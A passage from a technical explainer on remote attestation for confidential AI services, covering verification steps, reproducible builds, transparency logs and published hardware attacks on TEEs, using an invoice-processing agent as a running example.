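| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The chip makers for firmware, the operator for the agent's software |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | The customer, the operator or an outside service |
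| Relying party | Acts on the result | The customer's software, which decides whether to send the data |

One party can have several roles. In the exchange below, the customer's software, or client, is both verifier and relying party.

### One exchange, step by step

1. The client generates a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and sends it to the VM.
2. Software in the VM creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. It then computes H(nonce || public key), where H is a hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end.
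3. The processor puts this hash in a report, adds the VM's measurements, firmware versions and settings, and signs the whole report. The VM sends the client the report and the public key.
4. The client checks the certificate chain, firmware version, debug flag, measurement and freshness.
5. If every check succeeds, the client encrypts the request and the mail token so that only the holder of the private key can read them.

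Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes a working version of this exchange on SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential VMs. Edgeless's software puts a hash in the report's `REPORT_DATA` field. The hash covers the client's nonce and the VM's public key for TLS, the encryption that secure websites use. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea et al., 2026) points out that ordinary TLS identifies the server but gives no assurance about its software. Including the TLS key in the hash ties the encrypted connection to the measured software.

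The **certificate chain** shows who made the chip. On AMD machines, the firmware signs the report with a key specific to the chip. An AMD certificate authenticates that key, and AMD's root certificate authenticates the AMD certificate. The client must already have the root certificate, because a forger could send a false root along with a false report. The client must also reject unsigned reports, because under one setting AMD's firmware fills the signature field with zeroes instead of signing.

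The **firmware version** matters because old firmware may have known flaws. In a joint review with Microsoft, Intel confirmed six vulnerabilities in TDX, its technology for confidential VMs. Three of them broke TDX's main security guarantee by letting an attacker either forge attestation data or take complete control of the software that enforces the protection. A client that accepts any firmware version would also accept a machine that still has such flaws.

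AMD makes it hard to fake the firmware version. The chip derives its signing key from a built-in secret and the reported version numbers, and the firmware never reports a version newer than the one installed. The report also includes the version that was running when the VM started. Clients should check this too, because installing an update doesn't undo a break-in under the old firmware.

The **debug flag** shows whether the host may inspect the VM. Developers need this access to find faults, but it defeats the purpose of a TEE. AMD's report includes a debug setting in the VM's policy, and Intel's verification service gives the debug status as "enabled" or "disabled". A client should send real data only if debugging is off.

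To check the measurement, the client compares the reported hash with the reference value, which must come from a source other than the report. To check freshness, it computes H(nonce || public key) from its own nonce and the public key it received. If the result matches the value in the report, the processor signed the report after the client chose the nonce, and the measured VM supplied that key.

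### A register with three boot components

A confidential VM starts in stages, and each stage measures the next one before starting it. It records the measurement by extending a register, a small protected store in the processor's security system:

new = H(old || H(component))

Intel's TDX has four such registers. They start at zero, and software in the VM can extend them but cannot set them to a chosen value, according to Intel's specification (2025). H is SHA-384, a standard hash function with a 384-bit output.

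The arithmetic is easier to follow with a toy hash function. Let the hash of each component be a number below 997, and replace the formula with:

new = (31 × old + component's hash) mod 997

Here "mod 997" means the remainder after dividing by 997. The components are a bootloader (a program that starts the operating system), a kernel and the agent program. Real systems often divide these components among several registers.

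| Stage | Component's hash | Expected register | Register if the kernel's hash is 88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 |
| Bootloader | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Kernel | 87 | 895 | 896 |
| Agent program | 655 | **484** | **515** |

For the expected kernel, 31 × 412 + 87 is 12,859, which leaves a remainder of 895. If an administrator installs a kernel that copies emails, and its hash is 88, the register is 896 after the kernel stage and 515 at the end, although the bootloader and agent program have not changed. Loading the agent program before the original kernel would also change the final value, to 575.

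The altered kernel could now load a malicious agent program and record the hash of the honest one. But the bootloader recorded the kernel's hash before the kernel ran, and the kernel can't erase that entry, so recording the honest program's hash still gives 515.

The kernel could try to get back to 484 by recording a false hash. With the toy function this is easy, because 31 × 896 + 624 leaves a remainder of 484. With SHA-384, nobody knows a feasible way to find such a value.

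The final value doesn't show which component changed, so the VM can also send a log of every hash it recorded. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log and checks that the result matches the signed value. If it does, the log shows that the kernel's hash is 88 instead of 87. The log needs no signature, because false entries would produce a different final value.

### What Intel, AMD and NVIDIA reports cover

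| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A confidential VM | A confidential VM | A GPU in confidential mode |
| Measured at launch | The VM's initial memory | The VM's initial memory | The GPU's firmware and driver |
| Recorded later | Four registers that the VM can extend | No such registers in the report | No record of the model or the user's program |
| Versions | Processor and TDX software | Processor firmware and microcode | Firmware and driver |
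| Space for a value from outside | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | A nonce |

An Intel processor first produces a report that only the same machine can check. A small program called the quoting enclave, which also runs in a TEE, checks this report and signs a version, called a quote, that anyone can verify. Intel's certificates authenticate the quoting enclave's key.

SEV-SNP has a single launch measurement, which AMD's security processor extends each time the hypervisor adds a page of memory during start-up. Edgeless Systems makes this measurement cover the kernel, its starting files and its start-up options. Software that the VM downloads afterwards doesn't change the measurement, so the measured software has to check each download.

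An NVIDIA GPU has a secret fused into the chip. It combines this secret with its firmware measurements to derive the key that signs its reports, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). A chain of five certificates leads from this key to NVIDIA's root. The verifier reads the firmware and driver versions in the report, fetches NVIDIA's list of correct measurements for those versions and compares it with the measurements in the report, according to *EnclaveX* (2026).

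A successful comparison shows that the GPU is genuine and has approved firmware, but it doesn't identify the AI model. To give customers evidence of which model is answering, the software in the confidential VM has to measure the model's files and record the result.

### Tying the GPU to the processor

Valid reports from a processor and a GPU do not by themselves show that the two chips work together. If the VM's software uses whatever GPU the host attaches without checking it, the operator could attach an unprotected GPU and get the GPU report from a properly configured one on another server. The client would see two valid signatures while the unprotected GPU processed the invoices in readable form.

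The software in the VM therefore has to check its own GPU. According to *C8s* (2026), which proposes a design for running containers in confidential VMs, an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode needs a processor with the same kind of protection, and trust starts from that processor. Intel likewise considers checking the GPU alone less secure, because the confidential VM establishes trust in the GPU and manages the encrypted channel to it.

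Secret Network, which offers confidential VMs, links the processor's report to the GPU's through a field for outside data in the processor's report. The field contains the fingerprint of the VM's TLS certificate and the nonce from the GPU report, so a verifier can tell which GPU report the processor's report refers to. A dishonest host could still pass the same nonce to a different GPU, so the verifier also needs to know that the measured software checks the GPU at the other end of its own encrypted channel.

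Encryption can enforce the order of these steps. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the GPU releases the session keys for its confidential mode only after the attestation chain has passed verification. This arrangement encrypts the connection between the processor and the GPU, and the links between GPUs when a model needs several.

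Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have drafted a common format for combined attestation results and published it through the IETF. The format covers TDX virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A client that receives a combined result doesn't have to match the separate reports itself, but it does have to trust the verifier that matched them.

### Keys released only after attestation

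Attestation is most useful when a failed check makes the data unreadable instead of just producing a warning. The client in the invoice example does this by encrypting its request to the key in the report. A key service can do the same for stored secrets, such as mail tokens or a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a key service can use attestation to protect model weights. The weights are stored encrypted, and the service holds the decryption key. Software in the trusted execution environment (TEE) sends the service an attestation report containing a new public key. After verifying the report, the service encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends it back. The host can't decrypt this message, even if it copies it.

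This protection depends on who can change the key service's rules. With a cloud provider's built-in service, an attacker who takes over the right administrator account could edit the policy and get the key without any TEE. The provider itself might also be able to bypass the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss two alternatives:

- The owner of the secret can run the key service on its own machine. This takes away the cloud administrator's power over the rules, but the owner then has to protect the keys and verify reports correctly, which is difficult engineering.
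- The key service can run inside the TEE, so the key never leaves it. This is also difficult, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage of their own.

For the invoice agent, a customer should ask who can edit the rule that releases the mail token. If the operator can add a measurement to the approved list, it can approve a program that prints the token. The rule would then protect the token from the cloud provider but not from the operator.

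The operator also needs to remove versions with known flaws from the approved list. If the operator fixes a flaw but leaves the old version on the list, an attacker can start a genuine copy of the old version, get the key and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

### Who runs the verifier

If only the operator checks the report, the customer has to take the operator's word for the result. A green tick on the operator's website is no stronger evidence than a statement on its security page. The check may still help the operator, because it is evidence that the cloud provider started the right software.

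Customers gain the most by checking the report themselves, because they choose the nonce, the acceptable firmware versions and the expected measurement, and see the evidence directly. In practice a program does this, so customers also depend on whoever wrote it. If the operator supplies a closed-source app for this, the app could show a tick without checking anything. An open-source client that outsiders have examined provides better evidence.

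Chip makers also run verifiers. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a cloud service that receives the evidence, fetches the correct measurements and returns a signed result. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends this service in its title. NVIDIA also documents a verifier that runs on the user's own system, in *GPU Evidence Verification*.

Using the chip maker's verification service requires little extra trust in the chip maker's honesty, because a dishonest chip maker could already certify a fake chip. But it adds another system that could fail or be broken into. NVIDIA runs its verifier in an attested TEE, which reduces this risk for clients that check the verifier's attestation.

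Verification services can also depend on one another. According to its *Confidential Computing Primer*, the AI company Cohere uses Intel Trust Authority as the verifier for one of its confidential products. When a client asks Intel's service to check only a GPU, it sends the evidence to NVIDIA's service and copies NVIDIA's findings into a result that Intel signs.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to use an outside verifier. In the "passport" model, the operator's machine gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to clients. In the "background-check" model, the client receives the evidence and sends it to a verifier of its choice. Either can work if the client trusts the verifier and checks its signature. But a passport result may be old, so the client should check its date and make sure it names the key in use.

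Customers should also find out what the verifier compared. A chip maker can confirm that the processor is genuine and its firmware is current, but it usually doesn't know which agent program the customer expects, so a result of "valid" may cover only the hardware. In that case, the client must compare the software's measurement with the expected value.

### Errors behind a valid signature

Without a nonce, an operator can reuse an old report. The key in the report limits the damage, because only someone with the private key can read data encrypted to it. But an attacker who extracted the private key through a firmware flaw could keep sending the old report after the flaw was fixed, and read any data encrypted to that key. The same problem arises if the operator chooses the nonce, because it can pick one from a report it already has.

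It is easy to accept debug mode by mistake, because developers need it during testing and may forget to tighten the rule afterwards. In debug mode, the host can read the software's memory even when the software's measurement is exactly as expected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a debug-mode TEE can decrypt model weights, people outside the TEE probably can too. A mail token that a debug-mode TEE can decrypt is probably exposed in the same way.

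Measurements can also omit configuration. Suppose the agent program writes full conversations to an outside log whenever the `LOG_PROMPTS` setting is on. If the operator supplies that setting after launch and nothing measures it, the report is the same whether logging is on or off. Phala addresses this by adding a hash of the configuration file to one of the TDX registers. Edgeless Systems puts the hash of a policy in a separate field of AMD's report, so a client that compares only the main measurement would miss a change to the policy.

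Some omissions are part of the hardware's own procedures. Intel lets the software that builds a VM leave a page's initial contents out of the measurement, an option meant for pages that the VM will overwrite. On AMD machines, the hypervisor supplies a page that describes the processor's features. The launch measurement doesn't cover this page's contents, but AMD's firmware checks them for insecure values. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, adds that the kernel must use these checked values throughout start-up, because otherwise attestation gives no assurance that the host didn't supply the kernel with false ones.

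Checking a report only once is risky because the operator may later restart the VM with different software, or researchers may find a flaw in firmware that was previously considered acceptable. Checking before every message would be slow, and Birkholz and colleagues accept some reuse of results within a time limit. A sensible rule for the invoice agent is to check again whenever the VM presents a new key, after a fixed period such as a day, and when a chip maker announces a serious flaw.

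Repeated checks may still miss software that the VM loads while running. A TDX register changes only if software in the VM measures the new program and extends the register with that measurement. If the agent downloads and runs a plug-in without these steps, later reports will not show it.

An attestation check can fail without an attack. NVIDIA warned that some Hopper GPUs fail attestation after a legitimate repair that turns off a faulty memory channel, because the repair changes the GPU's measurements and drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognise the change. The client should still withhold the data until someone finds the cause. If the operator responds by switching off the check, everyone loses the protection.

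### What a valid report proves

A report that passes every check proves that the software covered by the measurements was loaded at a particular time on a chip from a certain maker with certain firmware. It does not prove which building the chip is in or who owns it.

The nonce proves that the processor signed the report after the client sent its challenge, but the measurements may date from when the VM started, which could be weeks earlier. The launch measurement stays the same even if an attacker has since taken over the program through a bug. The proof also depends on the chip working as designed and on nobody having forged or relayed the report.

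A valid report, like any matching hash, doesn't show that the software is trustworthy. The processor would also sign a report on a program that sends every email to its developer.

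## Tracing the attested program back to source code

In the toy calculation, the client accepted the invoice agent's VM if its register ended at 484. If the operator supplied that reference value, the customer has learned only that the VM runs the program the operator intended. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes what such a client knows as "something with this digest is running inside the TEE". A speaker at the open-source software conference FOSDEM (2024) explained how a dishonest vendor could exploit this by supplying the reference value of a malicious program.

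The measurement becomes informative once someone other than the operator can show which source code produces it.

### From source code to a matching report

An outside reviewer of the invoice agent would go through these steps:

1. Download the source code of one exact version, with its build instructions, and read it for anything that stores or sends the emails.
2. Build the program from that source.
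3. Calculate the measurement that the processor would report for the result. For a confidential VM, this may also cover the kernel and its start-up options, so the reviewer has to build or obtain those too.
4. Compare the result with the measurement in a valid report from the live VM.

If the two match, the reviewed source produced the software that the VM loaded.

Step 2 matters because an attacker can change a program between its source and its release. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happened in 2020 to SolarWinds, whose network management software many companies and government agencies used. Attackers broke into its build server and added code to the updates. The source repository stayed clean, so even reading every line of the source would not have revealed the added code.

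The comparison works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who builds the same source gets an identical binary. Even a one-bit difference would change the hash.

Few customers will rebuild the software themselves. In *They don't care about this*, a study of TEE builds, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) expect a small number of skilled users to do so and publish the measurements they get. Other customers would rely on those users, but they could choose whom to trust, and anyone could expose a false result by repeating the build.

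A matching hash also doesn't rule out a fault in the build tools. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained how a malicious compiler could insert a backdoor into the programs it builds, including new versions of itself. Everyone who rebuilt the invoice agent with that compiler would get the same compromised binary, and the hashes would match. Rebuilding the compiler with a second, trusted compiler can reveal the backdoor.

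### Why two builds of the same source differ

Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, drew on the effort to make the Debian version of Linux reproducible. The usual causes of differences are mundane:

| What varies | How it changes the binary | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | The compiler or an archive tool records when it ran | Set a fixed date for the build |
| Folder path | The compiler records where the source files were | Build in a fixed folder, or have the compiler replace the path |
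| File order | Disks list files in different orders, and the build tool follows the list | Sort the list first |
| Dependencies | The build downloads whichever library version is newest | Pin each library, by naming an exact version and its hash |
| Random values | The compiler invents identifiers, or the program leaves memory unset | Fix the random seed and set the memory |
| Secrets | The build creates a key or certificate, or includes a private signature | Supply secrets after attestation, and keep signatures outside the measured part |

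Wilde and colleagues found several of these in real software. They could match the measurement of CCF, a Microsoft framework for shared applications, only after its developers disclosed the folder path on their build server. Gramine, which runs ordinary programs inside a TEE, had build instructions for Ubuntu Linux, but its developers built the official release on Debian. Two other projects, which package the Nginx web server and the MongoDB database for TEEs, create a new certificate during every build, so their measurements change each time.

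Build tools can prevent some of this. Nix, for example, requires a hash for every input. Docker, the most popular tool among the developers Wilde and colleagues interviewed, packages a build environment, but a Docker build that installs a library without naming a version gets whichever version is current that day. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) points out that even Nix only reproduces the environment, so a compiler that records the time will still produce a different binary in it.

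Making builds reproducible can take many years. Debian needed twelve to produce its first fully reproducible system image, according to Hugenroth and colleagues. The share of its packages that failed to reproduce fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release.

### A study of 115 TEE deployments

In September 2026 Wilde and colleagues reported how often outsiders can complete these steps for TEE software. They started with 232 projects from a public list of open-source software for SGX, Intel's older TEE, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. They added 35 products from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. They then removed inactive projects, software that doesn't run in a TEE and products that a customer can't buy without contacting the vendor, which left 115 deployments.

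A deployment was testable only if it had public source code and a reference measurement that was either published or could be calculated from an official binary. The team built the latest release of each testable program by following its public instructions, then compared the build's measurement with the reference. If the build failed or the measurements differed, they asked the developers for help.

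| Outcome | Deployments |
|---|---|
| Neither source code nor a reference | 22 |
| Source code only | 59 |
| Reference only | 7 |
| Both, and reproduced from public documents | 7 |
| Both, and reproduced with the developers' help | 3 |
| Both, but not reproduced | 17 |

The first three rows cover 88 deployments (77%) that lacked one or both of the prerequisites. The study's headline figure of 91% not reproducible consists mostly of deployments that the team could not test. Of the 27 it did test, 10 (37%) matched.

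The count may be slightly too strict for the 59 projects that publish only source code. A customer of a live service doesn't need a published reference, because they can build the program from source and compare its measurement with the one in the attestation report. This works only if the build is reproducible, which the study didn't test for those projects.

The sample included both old and new software from Secret Network, which promises that outsiders can't view the data in programs on its network. The source code of its SGX software is public, but the official build contains a signature made with a key that the developers keep secret. Nobody else can produce the same measurement, so users have to trust the developers.

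Its newer software for confidential VMs did better. On AMD's SEV-SNP, the measurement matched. On Intel's TDX, the launch measurement and one of the four extendable registers matched, but the other three didn't, and the developers had not explained why. A client that checked only the launch measurement would have missed the mismatches.

### Build tools and priorities

Wilde and colleagues compared build tools across 84 projects, excluding academic prototypes. Three of the seven projects that mainly used Nix or the similar tools Bazel and Yocto were reproducible (42.9%), compared with three of the 57 that specified no main build tool (5.3%). Around 20% of projects that used Docker were reproducible. The difference is statistically significant, but the tools may not explain all of it, since developers who care about reproducibility are more likely to choose them.

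Interviews with 12 developers of SGX software suggest that the main obstacle to reproducible builds is that developers don't prioritize them. Eight gave reproducibility little or no priority. Only one called it a priority, and that developer's team does not release a version that fails the reproducibility test. Seven took "reproducible" to mean that others could get the same results by running the software, and only three described what the researchers meant, which was getting the same binary from the source.

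Making builds reproducible took moderate effort for the teams that had tried. One team had an employee work on it for five to six weeks. The developer who treats reproducibility as a priority estimated that it takes 5–10% of the development work, and said that customers like the idea until they learn what verification involves, then settle for a checkbox. Half of the interviewees work in academia, and people who agree to such an interview probably care more about the subject than most.

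The sample represents AI platforms poorly, so the 91% figure is not an estimate for them. About 83% of the deployments used SGX, while AI services that use TEEs generally run models in confidential VMs with GPUs attached. Fifteen deployments used SEV-SNP and three used TDX.

In the study's tests, all four SEV-SNP deployments that had both source code and a reference matched without the developers' help. This small sample shows that operators of confidential VMs can make them reproducible, although one interviewee considered reproducibility "virtually impossible to guarantee" for these VMs because they contain so much more software.

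Reproducibility can also lapse. Trail of Bits' *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* (2024) examined the reproducible builds of the TEE software behind the messaging app Signal and the payment network MobileCoin. Wilde and colleagues later reproduced Signal's software from public documents, but not MobileCoin's. Their MobileCoin builds matched each other but not the official release, and the developers didn't reply. A customer should therefore ask for a successful rebuild of the current version.

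### How a transparency log exposes a special version

Suppose the invoice agent has public source code and a reproducible build, and reviewers have approved the release with the measurement 484. The operator could still run a different version, with the measurement 515, for one customer it wants to spy on. If that customer's client gets its list of acceptable measurements from the operator, the operator can add 515 to that customer's copy.

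A transparency log makes this much harder to hide. It is a public, append-only record of every release, and the client rejects any measurement that isn't in it. So to spy on one customer, the operator would have to add 515 to the log, where everyone could see it, and reviewers would ask for the source code. Apple keeps such a log for Private Cloud Compute.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe how this works for logs of website certificates, and the same method suits software. The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure in which hashes are combined in pairs until one remains. With H as the hash function and || joining two pieces of data as before, the rules are:

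leaf = H(0x00 || entry)

node = H(0x01 || left || right)

The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 prevent anyone from passing off a node as an entry. The last remaining hash is the root, which the log signs. For a log with entries A, B, C and D, whose leaves are a, b, c and d:

AB = H(0x01 || a || b)

CD = H(0x01 || c || d)

root = H(0x01 || AB || CD)

An **inclusion proof** shows that an entry is in the log. If the agent's release is entry C, the client calculates c itself, and the log sends it d and AB. The client calculates CD and the root, then checks that the root matches the signed one. Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so a log with n entries needs about log₂ n hashes. For a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

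A **consistency proof** shows that the log has only added entries since the client last looked. Suppose the client saved the root AB when the log contained only A and B. The log now sends CD, and the client checks that H(0x01 || AB || CD) equals the new root. If someone had altered or deleted A or B, this check would fail. For a log of n entries, the proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 21 for a million entries.

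A dishonest log can still defeat both proofs by keeping two trees. It shows the targeted customer a tree that includes 515 and everyone else a tree that doesn't, and the proofs in each tree are valid. Laurie and colleagues warn of this and conclude that clients must treat the log as a trusted third party.

The remedy is to compare roots, because the two trees have different roots and no later tree can be consistent with both. Hugenroth and colleagues therefore rely on witnesses, independent parties who track the log and check each new root against the last. A client that accepts only roots signed by enough witnesses is safe unless many of them collude. The IETF draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (July 2026) builds this kind of outside signature into website certificates.

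Someone has to check a log to find a bad release, and by then the agent may have copied the emails. Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues accept this delay in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* because urgent security fixes cannot wait for every user to review them. They propose logging source code, builds and policies so that anyone who suspects a service can audit it afterwards. Microsoft has previewed a narrower service that logs each signature on its software releases.

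One of the interviewed developers pointed out that if the source of a fix is published immediately, attackers can study it and target users who have not updated yet. An operator could log the new measurement at once and publish the source a few days later, but customers would have to trust the operator in the meantime.

### Options for an operator that keeps its source closed

Many operators don't want to publish their source code. They can still give outsiders something to check:

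| Option | What outsiders can check | Whom they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the binary | That the VM runs this binary | The operator, for anything nobody finds in the binary |
| Let an auditor read and build the source | That the auditor's measurement matches the report | The auditor, for both the review and the build |
| Build inside a TEE | That source code with a certain hash produced the binary | The TEE's maker, the build tools and whoever reviewed the source |
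| Open only the parts that handle data | The source code of those parts | The operator, if a closed part can still get readable data |

**Publishing the binary** lets anyone calculate its measurement and lets researchers reverse-engineer it, but reverse engineering is slow and can easily miss a hidden function. Publication may also reveal more than operators want, because programs in Python or JavaScript, two common languages for agents, often run in a form close to their source.

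An auditor can read the source code under a confidentiality agreement, build it and sign a statement of the measurement. Customers then need to know who the auditor is and what they examined. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) argues that professional audits are not sufficient unless reviewers are held accountable. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest that auditors sign entries in the transparency log, which would leave a permanent record of who approved which version. The auditor has to repeat the work for each release, and agent platforms change often.

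**Building inside a TEE** removes the need for a reproducible build. Hugenroth and colleagues call the result an attestable build, and it works as follows:

1. A fresh TEE starts from a public image. It contains a small recording program and a sandbox.
2. The sandbox downloads the source code and gives its hash to the recording program before any build script runs. The recording program accepts only one such hash.
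3. The build runs in the sandbox, which then reports the hash of the finished binary.
4. The TEE signs the measurement of the image, the hash of the source and the hash of the binary together.

The build runs in a sandbox because a build script can run any code, including code meant to falsify the record. In tests on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the method added 42 seconds at the start and made builds 14% longer, or 62% longer with gVisor as the sandbox. It worked without source code changes on the Linux kernel and five Debian packages that were still not reproducible. Nitro Enclaves rely on Amazon's hypervisor and hardware, so users of this prototype must trust Amazon instead of a processor maker.

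An attestable build of closed-source software lets the customer verify that the binary came from source code with a certain hash, but not what that code does. Adding an audit makes the method much more useful. If an auditor signs the hash of the source code it reviewed, customers can check that the running program came from exactly that code, so the operator can't show the auditor a clean version and run another. The auditor doesn't have to build anything.

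Arko and Asad's company, Confidential.ai, offers a similar tool called Kettle for AMD's and Intel's confidential VMs. An operator can send its source code over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE, so the company that owns the build machine never sees it. Kettle's own image is reproducible, so customers can check the builder. But the version Arko and Asad described in April 2026 had no inner sandbox, so a malicious build script might be able to tamper with the record. This matters to a customer who distrusts the operator, because the operator writes the build script.

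Imamura proposes to automate the audit as well. Security tools examine the closed source code inside a TEE, which signs their findings together with the hash of the source. Customers can match that hash to the one from an attestable build. The prototype ran Bandit, a scanner that looks for common security mistakes in Python code. An operator could run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises customers to specify the tools and settings themselves. Even then, an agent that passes the scan may still not keep emails private. Imamura also recommends a neutral host for these machines, because someone with physical access may be able to forge reports.

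Customers who don't want to depend on one chip maker could ask for the same reproducible build to run in TEEs from several makers. Hugenroth and colleagues note that if all the TEEs attest to the same binary, only one of the makers needs to be trustworthy. A more distant possibility is to do without trusted hardware. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) presents a prototype that produces a mathematical proof that a compiler turned particular source code into a particular binary. Imamura thinks such proofs require too much computation for tasks as demanding as a full software build.

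**Open-sourcing only the parts that handle data** suits services in which those parts are small. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) applies this idea to routers such as OpenRouter. In its design, only a small open-source program in a TEE receives readable prompts. The client's owner audits and rebuilds the program, and the client then accepts only a measurement that matches the rebuilt program and appears in a public log. The program is short enough for a user's own coding agent to audit.

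An agent platform is harder to divide this way, because most of its components handle the invoices in readable form. An operator could keep some of this code closed and run it in a sandbox controlled by open code. The closed code could then read the emails but send them only where the open code allows.

Nobody can practically rebuild a large model's weights from source, but the server can still report a hash of them. As Imamura points out, customers can rely on that hash if the server's own code is open. They can compare it with the hash of the published file if the weights are public, but if the weights are closed, they can tell only whether the model has changed. Closed weights threaten privacy less than closed server code does, because the server controls where text can go. But an agent's model also chooses which tools to call, so it could still send an invoice to a stranger through a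 mail connector that the open code permits.

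## Deciding how far to trust the hardware and the connection

A reviewer who rebuilds the invoice agent and gets the measurement 484 no longer has to take the operator's word for which source code is running. But the reviewer still has to assume that the chip's signing key has never left the chip, that nobody can read the encrypted memory, and that the client's connection ends at the machine that produced the report. In 2025 and 2026 researchers found ways to break each of these assumptions. How much these attacks matter depends on the adversary, since several of them require someone to open the server.

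### Three attacks on encrypted memory

A server's memory chips sit outside the processor, so a TEE encrypts the data that the processor sends to them. In 2025 researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit fitted between the processor and its memory, to observe or alter that traffic. DDR4 and DDR5 are the two latest generations of server memory.

| Attack | Research teams | Affected servers | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
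|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and write access to memory that SGX protects |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon, with DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Secrets from protected memory, including an attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Intel SGX and TDX on later Xeons, AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Cryptographic keys on both makes, including Intel attestation keys |

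WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the traffic. On these servers, the processor encrypts a given value at a given address the same way every time, so an observer can gradually match encrypted values to readable ones, building what Intel (2025) describes as a dictionary. Encrypting differently on every write would prevent this, but the processor would have to store and check extra data for all of its memory, which would reduce speed and take up space.

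Battering RAM alters the traffic so that the processor accesses one memory address in place of another. The same team's BadRAM attack did something similar in 2024, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. According to KU Leuven, the new attack shows that the underlying hardware is still vulnerable.

The TEE.fail attack requires access to the server's motherboard, but not much money. The team used off-the-shelf parts, whereas earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. The Hacker News (2025) reports that some of the attestation keys the team extracted came from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted.

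### Why one stolen key defeats every check

The invoice agent's client accepts a report if a genuine chip signed it and its contents are right. Someone with a chip's signing key can sign a report with any contents. The false report can give the measurement as 484, the firmware as current and debug mode as off, and include the client's own nonce with the attacker's public key. This report passes every check, even though the program that receives the emails may not be running in a TEE.

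*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that the TEE.fail team extracted the provisioning certification key on Intel's TDX. This key certifies the key that signs quotes, so anyone who holds it can certify a signing key of their own. The team also showed that a stolen processor key undermines NVIDIA's protection, because the client relies on the confidential VM's software to check the GPU.

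The stolen key can come from a machine outside the operator's data centre. The IETF draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) describes a "diversion attack", in which someone who controls the network and has the attestation key of any machine in the world redirects a customer's connection to a compromised machine. Guards and cameras around the operator's servers don't prevent this, because the attacker can buy a server of the right model and open it at home to extract the key.

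### A root secret extracted by software

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a May 2026 attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone, without an interposer. The researchers first exploited a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware, which let them run their own code on its security processor. They then exploited weak access controls on the fuses that store the secret.

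Someone who knows the built-in secret can calculate the signing key for any version of AMD's firmware, including the latest, which defeats the scheme that makes firmware versions hard to fake.

Another 2026 attack, Fabricked, breaks SEV-SNP by misconfiguring the links that carry data between parts of an AMD chip. Attacks like this matter more to most customers than interposers do, because an administrator with deep control of the host may be able to carry them out remotely.

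### Whether "out of scope" is a sufficient answer

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail on 28 October 2025. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel states that the research does not change its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it does not plan any mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

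AMD's technical paper on SEV-SNP already contained this exclusion, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that threat models for confidential computing have always left out physical attacks. The exclusion also suits many customers, because a company that mainly fears other tenants, or a thief with a stolen administrator password, still gets the protection it paid for. A technician who fits a circuit board to a cloud provider's running server also takes a real risk of getting caught.

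But the exclusion fits badly with the reason for buying a TEE. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes that reason as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. An adversary that runs the chip also decides who may open the server, so nobody will catch its technicians tampering with it.

An operator that owns its machines can therefore break the protection by tampering with them. An operator that rents confidential VMs can't normally touch the hardware, but it could extract a key from a server of its own. Since it controls the address customers connect to, it could send them to that server. In both cases, the chip makers do not support the claim "not even we can read your data". An operator that makes the claim needs separate evidence about who can touch the machines, and customers need a way to tell which machine they have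 reached.

### Relaying a genuine report

An attacker can also misuse a genuine report by relaying it from an honest machine to a client connected to a different one. In 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led the main work on this attack in attested TLS, which adds attestation to a TLS connection.

An ordinary TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the client and the server each send a one-time public value, g^x and g^y. Each combines the other's value with its own secret exponent to get the same shared secret, g^xy, which an eavesdropper can't calculate. The server signs the exchange with the private key that matches its certificate. Both sides then derive the keys that encrypt their data. In intra-handshake attestation, the server produces its report before the handshake ends.

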